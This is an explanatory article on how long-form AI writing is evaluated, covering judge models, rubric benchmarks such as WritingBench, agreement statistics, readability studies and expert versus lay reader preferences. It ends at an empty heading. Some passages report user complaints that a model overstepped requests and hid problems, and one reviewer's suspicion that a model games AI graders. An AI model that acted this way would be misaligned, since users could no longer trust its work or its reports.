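# Long-form writing by language models: why benchmark gains and real quality diverge, and how to evaluate long outputs

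## What does a score on a long-form writing benchmark measure?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People now use these models to write stories, business reports, legal drafts and research papers that run to thousands of words. To compare models at this work, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. Each task on a writing benchmark is a brief, like the instructions a client or an editor might send to a writer. Each model receives a score, usually an average, that determines its place on a public ranking called a leaderboard. Often no human reads the documents during scoring.

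Long-form writing means a text of roughly a thousand words or more whose quality depends on how its parts fit together. In a report, for example, the conclusion has to follow from the analysis, and the sales figure on page two has to match the one on page nine. If the figures don't match, the report has a consistency error, which means it contradicts something it established earlier. A catalogue of two hundred product descriptions is long but doesn't count as long-form writing, because a reader can judge each entry without the others. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) names overall organisation, consistency across sections, and coverage and depth across subtopics as demands that set long documents apart.

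### Long inputs and long outputs

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 4,000 tokens of English come to about 2,600 words.

Long-context generation means producing a long output, often from a long input as well. Reading a long input may require only a short answer, as when someone pastes in a novel and asks who stole the letter. The two skills overlap, since a model that is three thousand words into a report must keep track of what it has already written. Research has focused overwhelmingly on reading. Wu, Bai and colleagues counted 104 papers on long contexts at the leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences of 2024, and only two dealt with long outputs. Yet users seem to need long outputs more often. Among 100,000 real requests,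 those that called for 4,000 to 8,000 words of output were nearly fifteen times as common as those with an input of that length. A language model estimated the output lengths, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

Long outputs are also much harder to score. A program can check the answer to the question about the letter, but nobody can write an answer key for a 5,000-word report.

### Judges, rubrics and references

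An older approach compares the output with a reference text, which an expert wrote for the same task. The metrics BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that the two share. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this suits open-ended writing poorly because no single correct text exists. *HoWToBench* (2026), a study of Chinese writing, found that overlap scores like these are also vulnerable to disturbances in the text, as are popular ways of using language models as judges.

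Most writing benchmarks now use judge models, which are language models that score or compare texts. Researchers give the judge the brief, the document and some instructions, and it outputs a score or a preference, often with a written explanation. The instructions may include a reference text or a rubric, which is a list of scoring criteria.

Verdicts come in three formats. In pointwise judging, the model scores one text alone, say 7 out of 10. In pairwise judging it chooses between two texts, and in listwise judging it ranks several. Pointwise scores are easy to average, but they depend on what the judge takes a 7 to mean. Pairwise verdicts avoid that problem but give only relative results. Results from different formats can't be combined. When a short-story benchmark by Lech Mazur moved from scores out of ten to pairwise comparisons, its new ratings were incompatible with the old ones,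 and the record in Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* stops at August 2025.

A reward model is a close relative of the judge model. Developers train it to predict which texts people prefer, and then use its scores as feedback while they train a writing model. For *LitBench*, Fein and colleagues took pairs of stories from a Reddit forum and counted the one with more upvotes as preferred. One type of reward model they trained gives each story a number r, and training shrinks the penalty

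−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected),

where σ turns the difference into a probability. If both stories get the same number, the probability is 0.5 and the penalty 0.69. If the preferred story leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty only 0.13. Nothing in the formula concerns why readers liked a story. It rewards putting the upvoted one higher, by whatever features of the text do the job.

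### From a brief to a leaderboard

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because it documents nearly every step of its construction. It aims to cover professional writing as well as fiction. The final version has 1,000 briefs, 555 in English and 445 in Chinese. They span 100 subdomains within six domains: academic and engineering, finance and business, politics and law, literature and arts, education, and advertising and marketing.

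Two language models drafted the briefs. Thirty paid annotators then collected source material for them, such as public financial statements and legal templates. Five experts removed unrealistic briefs and revised others. Including source material, the briefs average about 1,700 tokens, and the longest has more than 19,000.

Claude 3.7 writes five criteria for each brief, and human annotators check that they are reasonable. Each criterion has a name, a description and a scale in words. Inspect Evals' *WritingBench*, an implementation from the UK AI Security Institute, reproduces a brief that asks for the outline of a research paper on energy-saving control in buildings. One of its criteria is "Methodological Rigor". An outline with no meaningful discussion of method scores 1 or 2, and one with standard method sections but only basic coverage scores 5 or 6. A score of 9 or 10 requires coverage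 that extends to baseline comparisons and statistical analysis.

The judge marks each criterion from 1 to 10 and gives a reason. A document's score is the mean of its five marks, and a model's score is the mean over all briefs. The leaderboard multiplies the model's score by ten for easier viewing, according to the project's README file (X-PLUG, *WritingBench*, 2025). Judging so many documents with a large model is expensive, so Wu, Mei and colleagues also trained a smaller "critic model" on about 155,000 of Claude 3.7's evaluations.

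Suppose a town council wants a 2,000-word report on whether to replace its street lamps with LEDs, and supplies three years of electricity bills and a survey of residents. Two models each write a report, and the judge marks them as follows.

| Criterion | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use of the bills and survey | 4 | 7 |
| Recommendation follows from the evidence | 5 | 8 |
| Organisation | 9 | 7 |
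| Tone suited to councillors | 9 | 7 |
| Format and length | 9 | 7 |
| **Mean** | **7.2** | **7.2** |

Report A scores (4 + 5 + 9 + 9 + 9) / 5 = 7.2, and Report B also scores 36 / 5 = 7.2. In a set of 1,000 briefs, each report has very little effect on its model's overall score. Even raising a report's score from 7.2 to a perfect 10 would add less than 0.003.

### Four places where score and quality part

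A score depends first on the choice of briefs. If the council's real reports run to 10,000 words and draw on forty documents, a good 2,000-word report from two sources is weak evidence that a model can write them well. WritingBench is only partly a test of long-form writing. The building-energy brief is for an outline, and only 222 of the 1,000 briefs include a length requirement. Wu, Mei and colleagues' example of such a requirement is a 500-word summary. When they tested the models of early 2025 on the first version, most stopped at around 3,000 tokens, although the settings allowed 16,000. Only two models handled longer outputs well, and the top-scoring model, DeepSeek-R1, was not one of them, so a model could lead this benchmark without being able to write well at 10,000 words.

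A score also depends on the judge. Report A's 4 for its use of the bills assumes that the judge compared the report's figures with the bills. If the judge had relied on the confident layout and given a 9, the mean would have been 8.2. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a similar error, in which judge models gave more than 9 out of 10 to a pitch deck for a tutoring company in China whose business a 2021 policy had banned. In WritingBench, Claude 3.7 wrote the criteria and supplied the verdicts used to train the critic model, and two variants of Claude 3.7 hold the top two places in the final paper's table, at 7.91 and 7.85. They may well deserve those places, but the table can't confirm it because all the scores trace back to the same judge. Later users can overlook where the critic's training data came from. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a paper on training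 a model to write very long texts, describes the critic's training examples as human-annotated, but according to the benchmark's own papers they came from language models.

A WritingBench score can come from different judges. Inspect Evals uses Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, by default. In a test run on subsets of 200 briefs, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both writer and judge, the overall mean was 7.4, while the public leaderboard gave the same writer 7.848. Scores had shifted more in April 2025, when the WritingBench team changed the briefs, the criteria, the scoring prompt and the judge. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, fell from 7.43 in the first paper to 5.64 in the final one, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.55 to 7.70. Yet the order of the models that appear in both tables hardly changed. A score of 7.4 therefore means very little without a comparison to other models given the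 same briefs and the same judge.

Averaging hides differences that readers care about. A councillor who has to vote on the street lamps would want Report B, because Report A gets the money wrong, but Report A's good formatting makes up for that in the mean. If the two criteria of substance counted double, Report A would drop to 6.4 and Report B would rise to 7.3. Real results show a similar tendency. On briefs with a style requirement, Claude 3.7 averaged 7.9 over all the criteria and 8.6 on those about style alone. In the first version of their paper, Wu, Mei and colleagues saw this pattern in the more advanced models, and noted that the remaining criteria tend to concern content, such as depth and the use of source material. The marks that are easier to earn raise the average. A consistency error doesn't lower a document's score unless one of the document's five criteria covers it.

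Finally, a model can be trained specifically to raise its score. Wu, Mei and colleagues had two language models generate 24,000 new briefs from WritingBench's list of subdomains, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them. Their critic model picked the better half of the answers, and they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on those. Its score rose from 5.64 to 7.44, above the 6.81 scored by GPT-4o, a much more capable model. Some of that gain is probably better writing, since the small model was imitating a strong one. But the same critic chose the training examples and gave the final scores, and it had itself been trained using WritingBench's briefs and criteria, so we can't tell from the score how much of the gain a reader would notice. *LongWriter-Zero* also reports WritingBench results for a model after training, but it adds comparisons by human evaluators.

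### Validity

A test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. When the thing being tested is abstract and can't be measured directly, as with writing quality, psychologists speak of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this for benchmarks as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing it stands for. One aspect is content validity, which concerns coverage, such as whether the five street-lamp criteria include everything important in a council report. Another is ecological validity, which is how closely the task resembles real use. A third is criterion validity, which is whether the scores correlate with another measure of the same thing, such as the verdicts of expert readers, meaning people trained in that kind of writing. The verdicts of lay readers are another possible measure, and may differ from those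 of experts.

Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Among the papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. The definition of "good writing" is surely contested too.

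Validity is easy to confuse with reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) observe in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always picked the first text it saw would be perfectly repeatable but useless.

WritingBench provides evidence of criterion validity. In the first version's test, five annotators with linguistic training compared two texts from different models on each of 300 briefs. The final version reports 84% agreement with human judgement when criteria are written for each brief, against 67% and 58% when the criteria stay fixed. This is decent support for writing new criteria each time, but weaker support for the score itself. The test drew the two models at random, so many pairs must have set a strong model against a weak one, which makes the better text easier to identify. Linguistic training also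 doesn't qualify someone to check a tender or a legal opinion.

### How to read agreement figures

The usual evidence for a judge model is a preference accuracy figure like that 84%. Preference accuracy is the share of text pairs on which the judge agrees with the human verdict. With ties left out, random guessing would score about 50%, so an accuracy of 60% is only 10 points better than chance.

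Ties change the level of agreement expected by chance. Chen and colleagues include ties and count a verdict as correct only if it exactly matches the human one. If humans call a fifth of the pairs a tie, a coin toss that never produces "tie" is right on half of the other four fifths, or 40% of all pairs. The WritingBench annotators could also declare two texts equivalent, so the chance level for its 84% depends on how those cases were handled.

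Some researchers correct for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance agreement is 50%, an accuracy of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues computed both figures for 21 judge models on MT-Bench, an older benchmark of short chat answers. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with humans on 84.9% of pairs but had a kappa of 0.51. Correcting for 50% chance agreement would lower 84.9% only to about 0.70. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the accuracy figure leaves out and the kappa seems to include.

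Perfect agreement between judges is not a sensible target, because people disagree with each other. The paper that introduced MT-Bench, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), defined agreement between two types of judge, whether human or model, as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, agree on a random question. *Rating Roulette* (2025) puts agreement between two humans on that benchmark at 82.7%. These figures are for answers that average about 200 tokens, and they may not carry over to a document fifty times as long.

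Preference accuracy applies to pairs of texts. Rank correlation compares whole rankings, and runs from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. Suppose readers rank five models A, B, C, D, E and a benchmark ranks them B, A, C, D, E. Kendall's version compares the order of each pair of models. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one isn't, so the correlation is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Spearman's version uses how far each model's position differs between the two rankings, and gives 0.9. Neither version accounts for how far apart the models are in quality.

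Judges can rank models very similarly while agreeing much less about individual texts. Song and colleagues had three judge models score the work of 32 models on 100 WritingBench briefs. When they averaged each model's scores, the judges' rankings were almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. On individual texts, the correlation between two judges' scores averaged 0.72. Averaging over a hundred briefs cancels much of the disagreement, and the 32 models were not hard to rank because they ranged from raw ones that could barely follow a brief to strong reasoning models. The judges' scores diverged most on the best models' texts. Song and colleagues collected no human verdicts, so the 0.99 correlation is evidence only that the judges agree with each other.

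## Do readers notice the gains that benchmarks report?

In late 2026, many users said that the newest models had improved at code and mathematics but become worse at writing. If models wrote better with each release, the people who use them every day should notice.

In autumn 2026, the startup investor Y Combinator included language models that write well in *Requests for Startups*, a list of businesses it would like founders to build. Jared Friedman, who wrote the entry, says current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025, and calls this a structural issue, not a temporary glitch. Friedman argues that the training rewards that make models good at code "actively flatten voice and style", and that the big developers will always choose coding over style when the two conflict.

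In "Is AI getting *worse* at writing?", Fogarty (2026) shared Friedman's whole entry with readers of an AI newsletter. But the entry is an investor's pitch to founders and contains no data. Friedman also asks for a model "that people like talking to", which suggests that the complaint is mainly about conversation, and a model could be dull to chat with and still write a sound report.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

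OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, the day after Fogarty's newsletter. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists the company's results. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional work, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, its September predecessor, at less than a third of the cost. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. On the science benchmark Terminal-Bench-Science, it scored 9 percentage points higher than its predecessor.

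OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens. For example, on GDPval v2, the company's internal test of professional work, Astra gained 6.2 points while producing 22% fewer tokens. That figure appears in *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site ifanr whose title roughly means that Astra got a flood of bad reviews it didn't quite deserve.

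None of these figures measures the quality of prose. Some of the tasks produce documents, such as the legal assignments in a benchmark called Harvey LAB-AA, but ifanr reports a pass rate for those, which doesn't show how clearly the documents are written.

The early reviews were much less favourable than the scores. ifanr's *深度实测 GPT-6.2* (2026), a hands-on test, describes many complaints on X within twelve hours of the release. One well-known developer called Astra the worst model in OpenAI's history. Ten days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged that some people liked the model but most did not. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, collected reports from people with early access. The complaints in these three accounts are about several different things.

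| Subject | What users and reviewers reported |
|---|---|
| Writing | Answers too terse; summaries hard to understand; prose worse than before |
| Coding and long tasks | Unproductive loops; stopping before the work was finished; days of attempted improvements that left a project performing worse |
| Doing what the user wants | Misjudging the request; going beyond it; not reporting problems |

Only the complaints about writing are relevant to Y Combinator's claim. Someone who calls a model the "worst model" could be complaining about any of the three subjects, so counting angry posts tells us little about prose.

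In one of ifanr's tests, the reviewers asked Astra for a three-dimensional pop-up book that a player could walk through. Astra built it, then added a baffling delivery note about SwiftShader software rendering, a glTF export and a DNS failure. As ifanr points out, someone who only wanted a small demo might not know any of these terms. The note may well have been accurate, but it was written for the wrong reader. A test that examined only the finished pop-up book would miss this problem.

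Some of the terseness was intended. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI's guide suggests revisiting prompts that ask for concision. A user who kept an instruction to be brief, written for an earlier, wordier model, might now get answers that are far too short. Three months earlier, users had complained of the opposite. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) gathered Reddit posts from users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT who found their models wordier and full of jargon. The site is anonymous and devoted to AI's faults, so its selection is hardly neutral. Still, users in both groups found the answers hard to follow, whether they thought them too terse or too wordy.

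OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had more work to do on "making the models nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. His comment could refer to any of the three subjects in the table. Thibault Sottiaux, also of OpenAI, said more specifically that creative taste and ease of use needed improvement. According to Keverenge, Sottiaux also thought that some reviewers had missed substantial changes from the last three or four days before launch. If so, they reviewed a version that the public never used.

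Keverenge reports praise for finding problems that other models missed, for unconventional solutions and for 3D projects, but none for the prose. ifanr's testers liked the visual design of Astra's reports but thought its writing needed work. All these people knew which model they were using, and many had probably read others' opinions of it first.

The release also fits Y Combinator's explanation poorly. ifanr reports that Astra only matched its predecessor on an index of coding agents from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Sol, the cheaper model released with it, fell by 3 points. If Astra's writing did get worse, this index shows no accompanying gain in coding.

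The gap between scores and experience also appears outside writing. Mowshowitz quotes another benchmark, GDPx, on which Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, roughly how well a model's conduct matches what people want. The previous best was 9.3%. Yet Mowshowitz found the model "pretty misaligned" in use, and suspected that it was good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly.

### Which sentences are hard to read?

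In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted features in AI-generated text that earlier research on reading had linked to extra mental effort. The examples below come from their collection of model outputs.

| Feature | Example | Likely source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause with "that" left out | "one of the best genres you could pick" | The reader has to detect where the clause begins |
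| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The literal meaning fails |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader may first take the word as a noun |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It is unclear which nouns belong together |
| Long distance between related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches" | The reader must remember the subject until the verb arrives |
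| Rare word combinations | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | The next word is hard to predict |

They measured rarity by the share of neighbouring word pairs that never occur in a large body of reference text, and by how badly a simple statistical model predicts each word from the two before it. They corrected the distance between related words for sentence length, since longer sentences allow longer distances.

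The texts came from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models. Twelve models each held ten casual conversations with a user simulated by a language model. The nine stronger models also fixed bugs in five software projects and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner. All 14 wrote persuasive essays on seven school assignments, 980 essays in total.

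Clark and colleagues compared the models' conversations with film and television subtitles, their coding replies with posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and their essays with 2,934 highly rated essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. All nine stronger models paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things more often than the humans did, and used rare word combinations more often. In conversation, most of them also put related words farther apart and used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that".

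The choice of human texts limits the conclusions these results support. Film characters rarely explain topics like mortgage rates, so almost anyone giving financial advice would string more nouns together than they do. The comparisons with human writers on rare word combinations and inanimate subjects rely only on the essays, and an adult professional might use rarer combinations than a fourteen-year-old.

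A second comparison avoids this problem by using the models' own sentences. Clark and colleagues used a translation program to turn each sentence into Japanese and then back into English. Suppose a model writes, in a report on street lamps, "The tariff assumption bites in year three." It might come back as "The tariff assumption becomes a problem in the third year," which keeps the meaning but replaces the odd verb. If a feature becomes less common after translation across thousands of sentences, the model could have said the same thing in a more ordinary way and didn't.

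In all three settings, nearly all the stronger models used rare word combinations more often than the translated versions of their text did. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects, and relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" were more common in the translated versions, which suggests that the models tend to leave out optional words.

Translation would probably smooth out a distinctive human writer's sentences too, so a change isn't evidence of bad writing by itself. Translation made the least difference to text from Meta's small Llama models and two small versions of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. If the translator alone caused the effect, their text should have changed as much as the other models' text. Text from a third version of Olmo, trained to reason at length before answering, changed as much as text from the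 frontier models. Within the Olmo family, the effect was larger for the model trained to follow instructions than for the raw model, and larger still for the reasoning model, which suggests that the later stages of training are a source of these habits.

Essays are the closest of the three settings to long-form writing, but the effects were weaker there. Translation changed rare combinations and nouns used as verbs less than in the other settings. It changed stacked nouns significantly for only two models and left distances between related words the same or slightly longer. Clark and colleagues suggest that dense wording may build up over many turns of conversation, whereas each essay answered a single prompt. If so, a report that a model writes at the end of a long working session might read more like the coding replies, though they did not test this.

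The study also measured neither reading time nor comprehension, although Physics arXiv Blog (2026) writes in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* that "readers are paying the price". The evidence that these features make text harder to read comes from earlier experiments with other sentences, and some of the features are harmless in context. Few people would stumble over "one of the best genres you could pick", for example. The counts are strong evidence that models write differently and a good reason to expect some added difficulty for readers, but how much is unknown.

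### Does training on code cause it?

Clark and colleagues propose a cause similar to Y Combinator's. When developers train a model on mathematics and code, a program can check the answer without anyone having to understand the explanation. If shorter outputs are also cheaper, training favours dense wording.

The test used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. A correct sentence earned a point, minus a small penalty λ for each token. Most events allowed two correct versions, one a token shorter than the other, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote".

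Developers often add a second term to such training, with a strength β, which holds the model close to its original wording. In theory, the best strategy under both terms satisfies

log(short / long) after training = log(short / long) before training + λΔ/β,

where "short" and "long" are the probabilities of the two versions and Δ is the number of tokens saved. Take β = 0.04 and λ = 0.03, two of the values in the experiment. Leaving out a one-token "that" adds 0.75 to the right-hand side. A model that had used each version half the time would now leave out "that" 68% of the time. With λ = 0.1 the figure would be 92%.

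The results went in the predicted direction. With β set to zero, any length penalty made the model choose the short version almost every time. The model also began to leave out "that" in constructions the experiment had not trained it on, such as "was sure the door was locked". Only one of four unrelated constructions shifted, and only when β was zero.

The runs without a length penalty are the most relevant to Y Combinator's claim. With β at zero, the share of short versions ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on random variation in training. The reward for correct answers did not push the wording in any consistent direction, but the length penalty did. If large models behave the same way, a developer could relax the length penalty and keep the rewards for working code, which would make the problem less structural than Friedman suggests. Whether they do is very uncertain, since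 this was a small model writing single sentences. The study also does not show that the length penalty explains Astra's terse prose, because it covered GPT-5.6, an earlier model, and had no access to the training of any frontier system.

"Flat" is also a different complaint from "dense". Flat prose should be easy to predict, whereas Clark and colleagues found unusually rare word combinations. There is some evidence of flatness in fiction. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) collected 1,400 very short stories from models at different stages of training and found that later training made the stories more predictable. But the final stage of training for one of those models, Zephyr, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, not rewards for code, so the finding is about later training in general and can't be attributed to coding.

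### Comparing older and newer prose

Some changes in style between versions are easy to measure. Fogarty reports that the company Parse gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and found that "I'd" had become much more common in the answers. This annoys Fogarty and can annoy other readers, but more first-person phrases don't necessarily make a report worse.

Other changes run counter to Y Combinator's claim. In the study by Clark and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of them the margins of error did not overlap. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a similar turnover in the stock phrases of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Users notice a phrase such as "You're absolutely right!", complain about it and put it on mugs, and then it disappears from the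 next model. Since one release can reduce such faults, they do not look permanent, although the next release could introduce new ones.

Researchers who work with fiction writers have been more favourable. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling tool, describes new models' apparent creative-writing skills as improving. It cites a blind experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in which judges with graduate-level training in writing assessed short passages in the styles of particular authors. The models succeeded only after extra training on those authors' works. This is evidence of what a model can learn to do, but it doesn't show whether a 2026 model's ordinary prose is better than a 2024 model's.

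A claim that long-form writing has generally declined needs a direct comparison. An older and a newer model would write documents from the same briefs, and readers would choose between them without knowing which model wrote which. Y Combinator cites no such test, and neither Astra's early reviewers nor Clark and colleagues ran one. Readers would have to finish the documents, because a report full of awkward sentences can still reach the right conclusion. In the street-lamp example, they should also answer a few questions afterwards, such as how much the council would save and in which year. Otherwise the test could miss that readers preferred the smoother report but came away with the wrong figure.

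## Do expert readers and ordinary readers prefer the same writing?

The result of a blind comparison between an older and a newer model can depend on who the readers are. In one experiment, trained writers and members of the public chose between the same pairs of short passages. When the AI models had only been given instructions, the writers strongly preferred the human passages, while the public slightly preferred the AI ones.

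Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for an MFA, the American graduate degree in creative writing. They wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The instructions for each passage included twenty extracts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of a real passage to use as the content. Three writers imitated each of 50 authors, producing 150 passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then wrote one passage per author from the same instructions.

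Chakrabarty and Dhillon also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into extracts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the model to write the extract from the description. They left out the passage used in the test.

The 28 writers also served as the expert judges, though never of their own work. The 131 lay judges, all college-educated and born in the US or UK, came from Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. Judges saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content, without being told which was which, and chose the better written one. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided. In a second task, judges also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style.

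| Pairs in which the majority chose the AI passage | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, model only prompted | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Better written, model fine-tuned | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closer in style, model only prompted | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closer in style, model fine-tuned | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Experts chose the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted, but preferred the AI passages after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their abstract that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing". That is true of their verdicts on quality, but the preference before fine-tuning was weak. Lay judges chose the AI passage in 84 of 150 pairs (56%), and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in six. On style, they leaned very slightly towards the human passages.

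A larger companion study makes the lay preference more certain. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, collected 10,920 judgements from 28 trained and 516 lay readers. They report odds ratios, which here means the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is

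(p / (1 − p))².

Squaring makes the preferences look larger than they are. Lay readers' ratio of 1.82 for prompted models means they chose the AI passage about 57% of the time, and their ratio of 5.42 for fine-tuned models means they chose it about 70% of the time. Experts' ratio of 0.13 for prompted models means they chose the human passage about 73% of the time. This is lower than the 82.7% figure because it counts individual judgements rather than majority votes, which make a group look more decided than its members are.

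### What the two groups looked for

Experts agreed with each other far more than lay readers did. On writing quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 for prompted models and 0.67 for fine-tuned ones. For lay readers it ranged from 0.07 to 0.22, so one lay reader's choice is a very poor guide to another's. Their tastes may differ that much, or some of them may not have read carefully; kappa would be low in either case. The experts' agreement may come partly from similar training, since one of the writers said that MFA students tend to arrive with "the same canon".

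Judges also explained each choice. Lay readers often wrote that a passage "flows well" or was "easier to follow". One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for writing long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations, an average of 126 words compared with 79 for lay readers, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view and whether an image served the theme, and they penalised overwriting.

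Much of what experts disliked in the prompted passages seems to have been a recognisable AI style. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through Pangram, a program that detects AI text, which flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more confidently Pangram flagged a prompted passage, the less likely experts were to choose it, while lay readers' choices hardly changed. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of that link, so experts were also responding to other things.

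The fine-tuned model's win supports only limited conclusions. The model beat trained writers imitating Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, but was not compared with Moshfegh herself. Chakrabarty and Dhillon excluded the originals because judges might have recognised them. The 90 pairs also contain only 30 different AI passages, each compared with three human ones. Chakrabarty and Dhillon themselves say that the result doesn't support conclusions about long-form text. A 450-word passage can show whether a model can maintain a voice, but it is too short to show much about whether the model can sustain a plot or an argument.

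Earlier studies disagree even more. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five collections of stories and film synopses that people had already judged. Business students preferred the AI text in 57.6% of comparisons, literature students in 23%, and two groups of literary experts in 13% and 2%. But the more expert readers were also given better human writing. The business students compared a small language model's text with that of average writers, while the last group compared older chatbots' stories with ones from *The New Yorker*, which almost anyone might have preferred.

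Marco and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each reader to predict their choices from 17 measurable features of the texts. The readers fell into two clusters. Features such as sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most in the cluster made up mainly of lay readers, while the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and the movement of emotion mattered most in the mainly expert cluster. The clusters may partly reflect the stories, since the lay readers and experts had read different collections. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment is stronger on this point because both groups judged the same pairs.

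### How crowd voting works

Public arenas, websites where visitors compare models, are the largest source of ordinary readers' judgments of AI text. Arena's *FAQ* describes how the best-known one works. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer. The models' names appear only after the vote, and votes cast when the names are visible don't count towards the ranking.

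Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. On the scale familiar from chess, it assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings, and it finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The formula can take extra terms for features of the answers, such as length, so that a model gains less from them. Arena calls this style control.

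LMArena, under its earlier name, told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Models trained on reader votes are likely to take on the voters' taste.

Surge AI, a company that sells training data and human evaluation to AI developers, argues that arena users often spend only a few seconds comparing two answers, which favours confident prose and polished formatting. Surge gives no data on voting times, but the worry is plausible because anyone can vote without reading to the end. A voter who asks for the street-lamp report and gets two 2,000-word versions can see the headings at once, but would need perhaps a quarter of an hour to find a consistency error. Style control can correct for length, but it doesn't account for errors that voters miss because they stop reading early.

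Surge gives the example of some stories its staff saw, in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. A reader who skims will probably miss the contradiction.

First impressions can sway even expert readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers in their study after telling them which of the passages they had preferred came from AI. One said that when short pieces lack context, people can respond to whatever feels "smoother or more polished at first glance". Another worried that they had looked mainly for readability.

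Even a quiz with many readers may test only short passages. In March 2026 *The New York Times* published a blind quiz of human and AI passages. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text. FlowingData (2026) points out that these were short, isolated passages that didn't need sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now. That is a guess, and the quiz can't test it because it used only short passages.

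### Hemingway-bench

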